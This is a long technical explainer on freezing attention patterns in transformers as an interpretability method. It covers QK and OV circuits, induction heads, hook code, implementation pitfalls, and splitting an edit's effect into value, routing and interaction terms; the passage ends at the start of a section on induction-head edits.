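# Freezing Attention Patterns to Test How Edits Change a Transformer's Behaviour

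## Where an attention head reads and what it moves

Freezing attention patterns is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. It applies to transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a row of positions, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers often study a transformer by editing something inside it and measuring how the output changes. But an edit may change the information that the heads carry or the positions they carry it from, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone.

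To separate where a head reads from what it moves, a researcher first runs the model without the edit and records every head's attention pattern, the weights that set how much the head takes from each position. The researcher then runs the model with the edit and forces the recorded weights onto every head, so that no change in the output can come from heads attending somewhere new. The name "Freezing Attention Patterns Trick" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

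Both kinds of edit occur in practice, so a researcher can't assume either one in advance. Some of the clearest cases involve steering, where a researcher pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three language models towards or away from refusing requests, and freezing all the attention scores lowered the steering's performance by only 8.83%. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Transplanting only the attention patterns from a steered run gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering.

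### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and the results of the layers so far.

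A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, a head can take information only from its own position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately and passes its input through a non-linear function. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token.

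A position can hold more information than the token that sits there. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example "The Eiffel Tower is in". After a few layers, the residual stream at "Tower" may hold the information that this is a landmark in Paris, which the word "Tower" alone doesn't provide. A later head can carry that information to the position of "in", where the model needs it to predict "Paris".

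### One head's arithmetic

At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. W_Q produces a query, W_K a key and W_V a value. The query and the keys settle where the head attends. For a reading position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each available position j, which gives a high score when the two vectors line up. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With all the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and all the keys as the rows of K, the attention pattern is

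A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

and the entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the same computation head by head. The value vectors come in afterwards. The head averages them using the weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

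o_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij v_j

The first formula doesn't include the values, and the queries and keys affect the second only through A. So once A is fixed, the head's output is linear in the values. If an edit adds a vector δ to the value at position j, the output at i shifts by exactly W_O · A_ij δ, regardless of the other values.

No such rule holds when the attention pattern can change. An edit to the residual stream at one position usually changes the key there as well as the value, and because the softmax weights must sum to one, giving one position more weight leaves less for the others. For example, a toy head that reads three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values are the single numbers 10, 4 and 0, and we ignore W_O, the output is 8.30. Suppose an edit at the second position raises its value from 4 to 6 and, by changing the key,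 raises its score from 0 to 2. With the old weights frozen, the output rises to 8.51. With the weights free to change, the first two positions get about 0.47 each, and the output falls to 7.49 despite the increased value, because the edit shifts weight away from the unedited first position.

Elhage and colleagues based their account of transformers on this split. The query and key matrices only act together, as the product W_QᵀW_K, and so do the value and output matrices, as W_O W_V. The first product belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and the second belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. (The 2021 paper uses "QK circuit" for the whole path from tokens to attention scores, while Nanda's glossary uses it for the matrix product alone. The difference doesn't matter for freezing, which fixes the resulting pattern.) The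 attention pattern A mixes information across positions, W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position, and the two operations can be applied in either order.

The split leads to visible errors in small models. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", as in "keep in mind". The same head might also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep at". But the token it attends from affects only how much it takes from "keep", and not the content it writes, which depends on "keep" alone. A head that raises the probability of both phrases must therefore also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

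Another consequence is that a large attention weight needn't mean a large contribution. Heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when nothing earlier in the text matches. The value vectors at those tokens tend to be small, so a head can put most of its weight on one of them and move almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore displayed attention patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the corresponding value vector.

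### How one head feeds another

With one layer, the queries, keys and values all come straight from the tokens. In deeper models, an earlier head writes into the residual stream and a later head picks up what it wrote. Since the later head reads the stream through three matrices, the earlier head can feed it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Nanda's glossary illustrates them with "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

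- Q-composition goes through the later head's query. At "in", an earlier component has registered the word "located" and written that a place should come next, and this shapes the query.
- K-composition goes through the key. At "Tower", an earlier component has marked the position as the end of a proper noun, so the later head gives it more weight.
- V-composition goes through the value. At "Tower", the stream already holds the information that the landmark is in Paris, and the later head carries this to "in".

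Only V-composition can transmit an edit once the patterns are frozen. A change to a later head's query or key can affect only that head's attention pattern, which the researcher has fixed. The recorded patterns still include whatever Q- and K-composition contributed in the original run, but the edit can't change that contribution.

In V-composition, one head passes information to a second through the second head's values, and the pair behaves like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each move information forward by one position form a virtual head that moves it forward by two. Q- and K-composition don't have such a simple form because they pass through the later head's softmax.

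How much this matters for a real model depends on which type of composition the model uses. K-composition was the most important type in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. Their original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the keys of several second-layer heads and almost no other interaction. They later found a bug in the software behind the diagram. The corrected version shows more composition, with two of the second-layer heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the main K-composition link remains. So freezing attention patterns would hold fixed the central interaction between heads in one of the best understood transformers.

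### The induction circuit

That interaction produces an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the model uses two heads in different layers to predict "Potter".

The first is a previous-token head, which attends one position back. At "Potter" it attends to "Harry" and writes into the residual stream at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". The second is the induction head. At the later "Harry", its query encodes the current token. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Potter" matches the query and the induction head gives "Potter" a large weight. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Potter". The key at "Potter" therefore encodes the preceding token, while the value encodes "Potter"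 itself.

A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. At the start of the model, the residual stream at "Potter" holds nothing about "Harry", so a first-layer head has no basis for a match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for needing two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by letting every head blend the key at each position with the key from the position before, which builds the one-step shift into the architecture. One-layer models then became markedly better at predicting tokens late in a text, an improvement that normally appears only with two or more layers. This is fairly good evidence that the shifted key is what a single layer lacks, at least in small models.

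The circuit works even without statistics about which words tend to go together. Elhage and colleagues gave their model random sequences of tokens, repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues then defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

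In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a type of induction head that works through Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and brings back its position, and the induction head's query shifts that position forward by one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens and work alongside the token-level heads. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

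In the basic circuit, freezing can separate the previous-token head's effect on where the induction head attends from the effect of the value at "Potter" on what it copies. If a researcher removes the previous-token head's output and lets the patterns change, the key at "Potter" loses its information about the preceding token, so the induction head attends elsewhere and the prediction fails. With the patterns frozen, the induction head still reads from "Potter", and the copying should continue almost unchanged because the value there comes mainly from the token itself. Replacing that value with another name's value should change the prediction even with the patterns frozen.

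### Where the technique came from

Elhage and colleagues first presented freezing as a thought experiment that involved no edit to the model. They asked whether it was legitimate to study the QK and OV circuits separately, and suggested imagining two runs of the same model, with the second using the attention patterns collected in the first. In the second run, the QK circuits' contribution is already fixed when the OV circuits operate. Nanda, a co-author, defines the term more practically in the glossary as changing the network and then recomputing everything with the attention patterns held the same.

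The idea is a little older than the name. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from causal inference that separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. To study gender bias, they treated attention weights as the intermediate variable. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the treatment was to change "she" to "he". For the direct effect, they changed the pronoun and held a head's attention weights at their original values. For the indirect effect, they kept the pronoun and gave the head the weights it would have had after the change. In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of only 10 of the 144 heads matched the indirect effect of changing them all.

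Patching means overwriting an activation (any intermediate result inside the model) in one run with the one recorded in another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the common case of copying it from a run where some behaviour occurs into a run where it doesn't. Ablation means removing a component's contribution. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that this is usually done by setting the contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. Freezing is a patch that covers all the attention patterns at once, and the edit under study is a second intervention on top of it.

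## How to run the model with its attention patterns frozen

The basic experiment takes two forward passes through the same model:

1. Run the model on the prompt with no edit. This is the base run. Save the logits and every head's attention pattern, taken after the softmax.
2. Start a second run on the same tokens.
3. When this run reaches the chosen point in the model, apply the edit.
4. In every attention layer, overwrite the weights the model has just computed with the saved ones, before the head uses them to average its value vectors.
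5. Read the logits and compare them with those of the base run.

A third pass, with the edit but without step 4, gives the edited run. It's usually worth the extra compute, because any difference between it and the frozen-pattern run comes from changes in where the heads attend.

The code is short because interpretability libraries provide hooks. As TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, a hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a named point in the model. When a run reaches that point, the library hands the current activation to the function, and whatever the function returns takes its place. In the style of TransformerLens, an open-source library, the procedure looks roughly like this:

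```
def is_pattern(name):
    return name.endswith("hook_pattern")

# base run: keep only the attention patterns
base_logits, base = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=is_pattern)

def freeze(pattern, hook):
    return base[hook.name]            # ignore the new weights

def edit(activation, hook):
    activation[:, position] += delta
    return activation

# frozen-pattern run
hooks = [(edit_point, edit)] + [(name, freeze) for name in base.keys()]
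frozen_logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)
```

Without the `freeze` hooks, the last line produces the edited run. Elhage and colleagues described nearly the same procedure in 2021. Their edit replaced the heads' outputs, and they recorded the model's loss (its prediction error) instead of its logits.

### Which patterns an edit can change

A head's attention pattern depends only on its queries and keys, so changing a value vector in layer 5 doesn't change that layer's patterns. But it does change what the head adds to the residual stream, from which layer 6 computes its queries and keys. Editing only the values in one layer therefore leaves that layer's patterns fixed but lets the patterns in all later layers change, so those need to be frozen explicitly.

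Where the patterns first become free to change depends on the edit:

| Edit | First patterns that can change |
|---|---|
| One position's value vector in layer L | Layer L + 1 |
| One head's output in layer L | Layer L + 1 |
| The MLP's output in layer L | Layer L + 1 |
| A direction added to the residual stream just before layer L | Layer L |
| A swapped input token | The first layer |

The second row holds because the heads in a layer work in parallel, and the third because the MLP in a standard layer comes after attention. The two runs are identical below the layer in the right-hand column, so the researcher can skip saving the patterns from those lower layers. Freezing makes no difference if the edit changes only values in the last attention layer.

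The edits also differ in how many components they affect. A direction added to the residual stream reaches every later head and MLP, and the MLPs can respond to it non-linearly even with the patterns frozen. An edit to one value vector is narrower, but it can still affect several heads, because many recent models share one set of keys and values among a group of heads (grouped-query attention). For these models, TransformerLens stores fewer value matrices than heads. A change to a shared value vector passes through every head in the group, weighted by each head's own pattern. To affect a single head, the researcher has to edit that head's output instead.

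### Matching tokens and positions

An attention pattern is a square table with one row and one column per token. If the edit replaces a word in the prompt, the new prompt must therefore have as many tokens as the old one, or the saved table won't fit. Changing "she" to "he", as Vig and colleagues did, works because each is a single token, but replacing a common name with a rare one may not work, since the tokenizer might split the rare name into several tokens.

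Corresponding words must be at the same positions in both prompts, as well as the prompts being equal in length, because the table is indexed by position. Suppose the base prompt is "Yesterday Anna met Tom" and the new one is "Anna met Tom yesterday", with one token per word. A head that attends from "met" to "Anna" in the base prompt has a large weight in row 3, column 2. If the researcher forces this pattern onto the new prompt, the head attends from "Tom" to "met" instead. The run finishes without an error message, but its output has little to do with the question.

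Researchers avoid this by building pairs of prompts that line up token by token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses such pairs, and every patch takes its activation from the same position in the other prompt's unedited run. Strings of digits are also convenient. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai library, uses them with Google's Gemma model, which gives every digit its own token, so any two strings of 40 digits align.

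### Whose patterns to use

The frozen patterns normally come from the base run on the same prompt, or on the original prompt if the edit swaps a token. Taking them from an unrelated prompt instead tests whether the routing alone can carry a behaviour from one prompt to another. The Penzai tutorial swapped values and then patterns between prompts in four induction heads that Gemma 7B relies on to copy repeated digits. It first ran a repeating string with the four heads' value vectors taken from a string that didn't repeat. The model confidently continued the first string with digits from the second. The tutorial then ran the non-repeating string with the heads' patterns from the repeating one, so that they attended where they would when copying. The model showed only slight copying, and supplying the values as well didn't restore it. The tutorial suggests that later MLP layers suppress these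 heads' output, or at least fail to amplify it, unless the model has already detected that the text repeats. That seems plausible, and it points to a general difficulty with borrowed patterns, since the rest of the model still responds to the prompt it was given.

The frozen pattern can also be an average over many prompts. Each row of the average still sums to one, so it is a valid pattern, but it may be one that no real run produces. If a head puts all its weight on position 3 in half the prompts and on position 5 in the other half, the average puts half the weight on each position, and the head mixes information from both tokens. Averaging therefore makes most sense for heads that attend the same way on every prompt, such as previous-token heads.

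A researcher can also write the attention pattern by hand. To switch off induction heads, the Penzai tutorial moved all of their attention weight to the token that marks the start of the text, where these heads already attend by default. It did this instead of setting the weights to zero, which might push the model's activations outside their usual range.

### All heads or only some

Freezing every head tests whether an edit can work without any head changing where it attends. If the effect disappears, at least one head had to change its attention pattern, but the test doesn't show which. Freezing only some of the heads can narrow this down, but the others can still respond to the edit and may compensate for the frozen ones.

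One way to choose the subset is to test heads one at a time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* does this for its attention patches, testing all 1,152 heads of its model on prompt pairs reserved for the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) goes further by patching each selected head's pattern and OV contribution in separate tests. For one head, patching the pattern alone scored 0.35 on the paper's measure of how well a patch recovers the original effect, while patching the OV contribution alone scored 0.88.

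Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that substitute for each other. In the Penzai tutorial, disabling all four induction heads stopped Gemma from copying digits, but restoring any one of them brought the copying back. If an edit worked by changing the attention patterns of four such heads, freezing any one of them would probably change very little, and a researcher who ran only those tests would wrongly conclude that the attention patterns didn't matter.

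### Before or after the softmax

Freezing whole patterns gives the same result whether the researcher saves the scores that go into the softmax or the weights that come out, because the same scores always give the same weights. The choice matters when the researcher overwrites only part of a row.

The toy head from the previous section gave three positions weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With values of 10, 4 and 0, its output was 8.30. Suppose we want to stop the head from attending to the first position. If we set that position's score to a very large negative number, the softmax moves its weight to the other two positions, which get 0.5 each, and the output is 2.00. If we instead leave the scores alone and set the first weight to zero after the softmax, we remove most of the head's total attention weight, because the other two weights stay at about 0.11 and the row sums to only 0.21.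 The output is then 0.43.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* blocks attention in the first way and lets the softmax renormalise the rest. A researcher can get the same result by editing the weights directly and then rescaling the row to sum to one. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) similarly notes that, in its own method, scaling the weights and renormalising them is equivalent to adding a bias to the scores.

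"Attention scores" can mean the values before or after the softmax. In TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `hook_attn_scores` refers to the values before the softmax and `hook_pattern` to those after it. But Cheng and colleagues say they freeze "attention scores" when they save the attention weights, which are the values after the softmax. Anyone replicating a result should check which of the two a paper means.

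### Normalisation

The rest of the model is still nonlinear when the attention patterns are frozen. The MLPs are nonlinear, and so is the normalisation step before each attention part and each MLP, which rescales the vector at every position to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned weights. An edit changes the vector, so it also changes the number the vector is divided by.

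For a two-entry vector (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13), if we ignore the learned weights. Adding an edit of (0, 4) changes the vector to (3, 8), which raises the root mean square to 6.04 and makes the normalised vector (0.50, 1.32). The first entry shrinks by about 40% even though the edit didn't touch it. The same rescaling occurs in Cheng and colleagues' derivation for steering. The steering vector appears in the denominator at each position, so it scales everything else the position holds up or down, including what the heads read into their value vectors.

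A researcher can also save the denominators in the base run and freeze them along with the patterns. In the example, the edited vector would then normalise to (0.85, 2.26), and doubling the edit would exactly double its effect. This is useful for dividing an output into contributions that add up, and attribution graphs depend on it. But it moves the run further from anything the model does in practice, and a large edit may reach later layers at a size they never normally receive. If the researcher only wants to know whether an edit needs new routing, letting the denominators change seems the better default, because only routing is then held fixed.

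A middle option between freezing the normalisation's denominator and recomputing it is to use a linear approximation. The Penzai tutorial did this for the final normalisation, approximating it around a base run with the induction heads switched off. This differs slightly from freezing the denominator, because the approximation includes the first-order change in the denominator as the input changes.

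### Freezing while the model writes

So far the text has been fixed in advance. When the model generates text, an edit changes the tokens it produces, so after a few words the base run and the edited run have different inputs. If the unsteered model refuses a request and the steered model answers it, the attention patterns saved during the refusal are useless for the answer.

Cheng and colleagues solved this by alternating between two passes for every new token. First they ran the model without steering on the text so far and saved the attention weights. Then they ran it with steering on the same text, overwrote the weights at every layer with the saved ones, and added the most probable next token to the text. Both passes then started again from the longer text. (The same scheme works for value vectors, and the researchers used it to freeze those in a separate experiment.)

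In this scheme, the base run is the unsteered model reading text that the steered model wrote. The steering vector therefore can't change the attention patterns directly within each pass, but it can still affect them through the tokens already generated. If steering causes the model to open with "I cannot", the unsteered pass will attend to those words as it would to any others, and the frozen attention weights will include that. An edit that works mainly by getting the first few tokens right could therefore look independent of routing for the rest of the response. Measuring the effect separately at the first generated token would help to rule this out.

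Freezing the patterns takes two passes per token instead of one, but neither pass has to reprocess the earlier tokens. Positions can't attend to later ones, so adding a token leaves the earlier rows of the pattern unchanged. A researcher who stores keys and values separately for each run has to transfer only one new row per head at each step.

### Software and memory

The main practical obstacle is that most software for running language models never produces the attention pattern as a complete table. The usual method is FlashAttention, which *GatedFWA* (2025) describes as the default across modern language-model software. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks within the processor's fastest memory, immediately multiplies each block by the corresponding values, and keeps only running totals. At the end, it holds only the product of weights and values, as *OrigaMI* (2026) points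 out, so a hook has no attention pattern to save or overwrite.

The simplest remedy is to switch to an ordinary attention implementation, which in the Hugging Face library means setting `attn_implementation="eager"`. A researcher can also supply a custom attention function, but unless they register a matching mask function too, the library skips the mask that stops positions from attending to later tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. The base run could then record patterns that include attention to later tokens, without raising an error.

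The ordinary implementation is slower and needs much more memory, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a text of 1,024 tokens produces about 151 million weights, which take up a manageable 600 megabytes at four bytes each. For a model with 1,152 heads and a text of 10,000 tokens, the patterns would take up 230 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight.

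Some recent tools get around this when the aim is only to read the patterns. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, leaves FlashAttention running, saves the input to each attention layer, and recomputes the map it needs from a single head. *OrigaMI* modifies the FlashAttention code to also export every weight above a chosen threshold. The export stays small because each row sums to one, so at a threshold of 0.05, at most 20 weights per row are exported. This isn't enough for exact freezing, because the export omits the many small weights below the threshold.

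To freeze attention, it is better to save the base run's queries and keys than its patterns. If a head in the second run receives these queries and keys together with its own edited values, it recomputes the frozen pattern, and FlashAttention can do this without forming the table. The memory needed then grows in proportion to the text's length. With queries and keys of 128 numbers each, the 230 gigabytes in the example above fall to about 6 gigabytes.

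Penzai already works on this principle. It runs all versions of the experiment as one batch. Before each layer computes its queries and keys, an inserted step replaces each version's input to that computation with the base version's. The layer still computes each version's values from that version's own input. Because all versions pass through each layer together, the researcher doesn't have to store anything between runs. To freeze only some layers, the researcher leaves the step out of the others.

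### Checking the set-up

The first frozen-pattern run should include no edit. Every overwritten weight should equal the one it replaces, so the logits should match those of the base run, apart from tiny rounding differences. The Penzai tutorial includes a similar check, in which both versions in its rewired model receive the same tokens and the model should behave as it did originally. A mismatch usually means that the patterns are in the wrong layers, a mask is missing, or the two runs used different attention implementations.

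A set-up that freezes nothing also passes this test, because if the hooks never take effect, the unedited model computes its normal patterns and the logits match perfectly. This can happen in version 3 of TransformerLens, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of rebuilding it. Its basic attention component passes the input to the original code and places hooks only on the input and output. Other components recompute attention step by step and do run a hook on the pattern, so whether overwriting works can depend on the model. One more run can check this by overwriting the patterns with something obviously wrong, such as equal weight on every available position. If the hooks work, the logits should change.

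Leftover hooks cause a similar problem. In TransformerLens, a hook added through `run_with_hooks` disappears after the run, but one added by hand stays until the researcher removes it. If a steering hook from an earlier experiment is still attached, the base run is steered too, and the two runs will agree even though neither shows the unedited model. Comparing the base logits with those of a freshly loaded copy of the model will catch this.

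## What a frozen-pattern run measures

The edited run and the frozen-pattern run differ only because heads attend somewhere new. When an edit changes both attention weights and values, the gap between the runs includes the effect of changed routing alone plus an effect that occurs only when both change together.

### Splitting the change in one head

Take one head at one reading position. Let A0 be its row of attention weights in the base run and V0 its value vectors, and suppose an edit changes these to A0 + ΔA and V0 + ΔV. We can ignore the output matrix W_O, which is linear and so applies to each term separately. The head's output then goes from A0·V0 to (A0 + ΔA)·(V0 + ΔV). Multiplying out and subtracting the base output gives

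total change = A0·ΔV + ΔA·V0 + ΔA·ΔV

The value effect, A0·ΔV, applies the old attention weights to the change in values. The routing effect, ΔA·V0, applies the change in weights to the old values. The interaction, ΔA·ΔV, gets contributions only from positions where both the weight and the value change.

Suppose a head reads two positions with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the values there are the single numbers 4 and 0. The output is 3. An edit changes both weights to 0.5 and the first value to 2, so the output falls to 1. Combining the old and new weights with the old and new values gives four runs:

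| | Base values (4, 0) | Edited values (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Base weights (0.75, 0.25)** | 3.0 (base run) | 1.5 (frozen-pattern run) |
| **Edited weights (0.5, 0.5)** | 2.0 (pattern-only run) | 1.0 (edited run) |

The pattern-only run leaves out the edit but uses the attention patterns from the edited run. In the table, the value effect is −1.5 (from 3.0 to 1.5) and the routing effect is −1.0 (from 3.0 to 2.0). These sum to −2.5, but the total change is only −2.0, so the interaction is +0.5. The value effect multiplies the drop of 2 at the first position by the old attention weight of 0.75. In the edited run that weight is only 0.5, so the value effect overstates the drop's contribution by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

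Freezing the patterns therefore removes 0.5 of the edit's effect of 2.0. This 0.5 is the sum of the routing effect, −1.0, and the interaction, 1.5. Separating the two requires the pattern-only run.

In some cases an edit's whole effect comes from the interaction between changed values and changed attention patterns. Suppose a head puts practically all its weight on the first of two positions, and the value at both is 0. An edit writes a value of 4 at the second position and moves the head's attention there, so the output rises from 0 to 4. With the patterns frozen, the head doesn't read the new value and the output stays at 0. With only the patterns changed, the head attends to the second position, but the value there is still 0, so the output is too. This is plausible because a single edit to the residual stream can both write new information and attract attention to it.

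### Where the interaction goes

Some researchers split the change into two terms instead of three, and the interaction has to go into one of them. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, add a vector for some concept to a model's internal state at one of ten positions and ask the model which position they altered. They write the change in a head's output as

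total change = (A0 + ΔA)·ΔV + ΔA·V0

This is exact, and they point out that the first term includes the interaction. In the example above, both terms come to −1.0, so values and routing appear to contribute equally. The interaction could just as well go into the routing term:

total change = A0·ΔV + ΔA·(V0 + ΔV)

The terms are now −1.5 and −0.5, so values appear to account for three quarters of the change, even though the head and the edit are the same in both cases. A claim that values account for some percentage of an effect therefore means little unless the reader knows which split it uses.

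In the introspection study, removing the value term reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the routing term did. We can't infer from this that the models' reports would stay accurate with frozen patterns, because the value term uses the attention weights from the edited run. The published averages aren't enough to determine how large the interaction was. In Qwen3-4B, for concepts that the model located relatively well, the change in a head's attention vector had an average length of 0.085, compared with 0.367 for the whole edited vector. Even a small shift in attention towards positions altered by the injection could account for much of the value term if most of the original attention was on unaltered positions.

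Zou and colleagues split the attention scores the same way, into a term for changed keys and a term for changed queries. They count the product of the two changes under keys, and warn that it isn't negligible in Gemma-3-12B, where the queries changed by about 26% of their original length.

For small edits, the choice of split matters less. If we halve the example's changes, the weights become 0.625 and 0.375 and the first value becomes 3. The value and routing effects halve to −0.75 and −0.5, but the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, 0.125, because it is a product of two changes. In the limit of a tiny edit, the interaction vanishes and the head's response is the sum of a value part and a routing part. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the value part for a single attention layer. If we ignore how the weights depend on the input,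 a head's sensitivity to the residual stream at an earlier position is its attention weight there times W_O W_V. Steering vectors and token swaps are usually not tiny, so we need to measure their interaction separately.

### From one head to the whole model

In a deeper model, we can't treat the patterns and the values as two independent sets of numbers. If a head in layer 1 attends somewhere new, it changes the residual stream from which layer 2 computes its values. The four runs still work if we define them by what the researcher controls:

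- whether the edit is present
- whether the patterns come from the base run or the edited run

The model recomputes everything else. The interaction is then the edited run's output, minus the frozen-pattern run's output, minus the pattern-only run's output, plus the base run's output. In the example, this is 1.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 + 3.0 = 0.5, as before.

The routing effect now includes attention-pattern changes caused by value changes in an earlier layer. So a large routing effect doesn't imply that the edit acted directly on the QK circuit.

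#### When the frozen model is linear

In a model that has only attention layers and no normalisation, freezing has an especially clean result. Elhage and colleagues expand such a model into a sum of paths that lead from the input tokens to the logits. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, W_U the final matrix that turns vectors into logits, and t_j the token at position j, written as a list of zeros with a single 1. In a two-layer model, three types of path contribute to the logits at position i:

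| Path | Contribution to the logits at position i |
|---|---|
| Straight down the residual stream | W_U W_E t_i |
| Through one head h | A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j, summed over j |
| Through head h1 and then head h2 | (A^h2 A^h1)_ij · W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E t_j, summed over j |

Here W_OV is short for W_O W_V. In an ordinary run, the attention patterns A also depend on the tokens, so replacing a token changes both t and A. With the patterns frozen, every path is a fixed matrix applied to a token, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The effects of two token swaps then add up exactly, and each logit is exactly the sum of contributions from the input tokens. More layers only add longer paths, so this holds at any depth.

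This does not hold in a standard transformer, where normalisation and the MLPs' activation functions are still non-linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the MLPs' activation functions as constants for one input, which gives one matrix per input token. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these matrices reproduced the final output vectors of several families of models with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The matrices describe the model only for that prompt, though.

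Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) also hold the attention weights constant, but they replace each MLP with a linear approximation around a chosen input. They trace a quantity, such as the difference between the logits for "she" and "he", back through the model to find which direction in an earlier layer influences it. Normalisation hardly changed these directions. Those computed with and without it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. It did affect the strength of the influence, which depends on the length of the vector being normalised. If only the direction matters, the MLPs are therefore probably a more serious obstacle than normalisation.

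#### What the value effect includes

In a standard model, the frozen-pattern run measures an edit's effect on the output through every route except changes in attention patterns. Those routes include the direct path along the residual stream and the responses of MLPs and normalisation, so a large value effect for a whole model doesn't show that attention heads transmitted the edit. An MLP at the edited position may have produced most of the effect. A researcher could test this by freezing the MLPs' outputs as well, or by freezing the heads' outputs instead.

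MLPs also produce interactions, even where no position has both a new weight and a new value. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. Its input is 1 in the base run. Altered values carried by one head would add 1.5, and a second head's new attention pattern would add another 1.5. Either change alone brings the input to 2.5, so the neuron still outputs 0, but both together bring it to 4, and the neuron outputs 1. Neither the frozen-pattern run nor the pattern-only run would show any effect from this neuron.

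### What a small loss under freezing shows

If an edit has nearly the same effect whether or not the attention patterns are frozen, it didn't need to change the routing. Routing can still be important, because the recorded patterns determine how information moves between positions. In one head, the value effect is A0·ΔV, where A0 is the recorded pattern and ΔV is the change in the values. If A0 gave the edited position zero weight, the head would pass on none of the edit.

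Freezing attention patterns tests whether an edit has to change them to affect the prediction. The edit may still depend on the existing patterns, and testing that requires removing them. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a later head carries the information about Paris from "Tower" to "in". Suppose a researcher replaces that information with information about Rome, and the head attends to "Tower" exactly as before. The prediction changes to "Rome" whether or not the patterns are frozen. But if the researcher blocked attention from "in" to "Tower", the model would lose its main source of information for either answer.

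The new patterns can have an effect on their own even when the loss is small. If the edit in the earlier example instead set both values to 0, while still moving the weights from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5), the edited run and the frozen-pattern run would both output 0, so the loss under freezing would be zero. But the new weights applied to the old values would give 2 instead of 3, a routing effect of −1.0. An interaction of +1.0 cancels this effect, because where the head attends doesn't matter once both values are 0. The zero loss shows that the edit didn't need changed routing, but not that the edit left routing alone or that the change in routing was harmless.

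If freezing the attention patterns removes much of an edit's usual effect, at least one changed pattern must have contributed to that effect. But the contribution may depend on an interaction between the new patterns and the new values. For example, if an edit writes a new value and attracts attention to it, freezing the patterns can remove the whole effect, even though the new patterns would do nothing without the new value.

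### Editing [A][B]...[A]

Induction heads show how much the result of a frozen-pattern run depends on which token a researcher edits. In a text of the form [A][B]...[A], such as "Harry Potter" followed later by "Harry", the model predicts "Potter". We assume here that each name is one token and that the circuit works in its simplest form.

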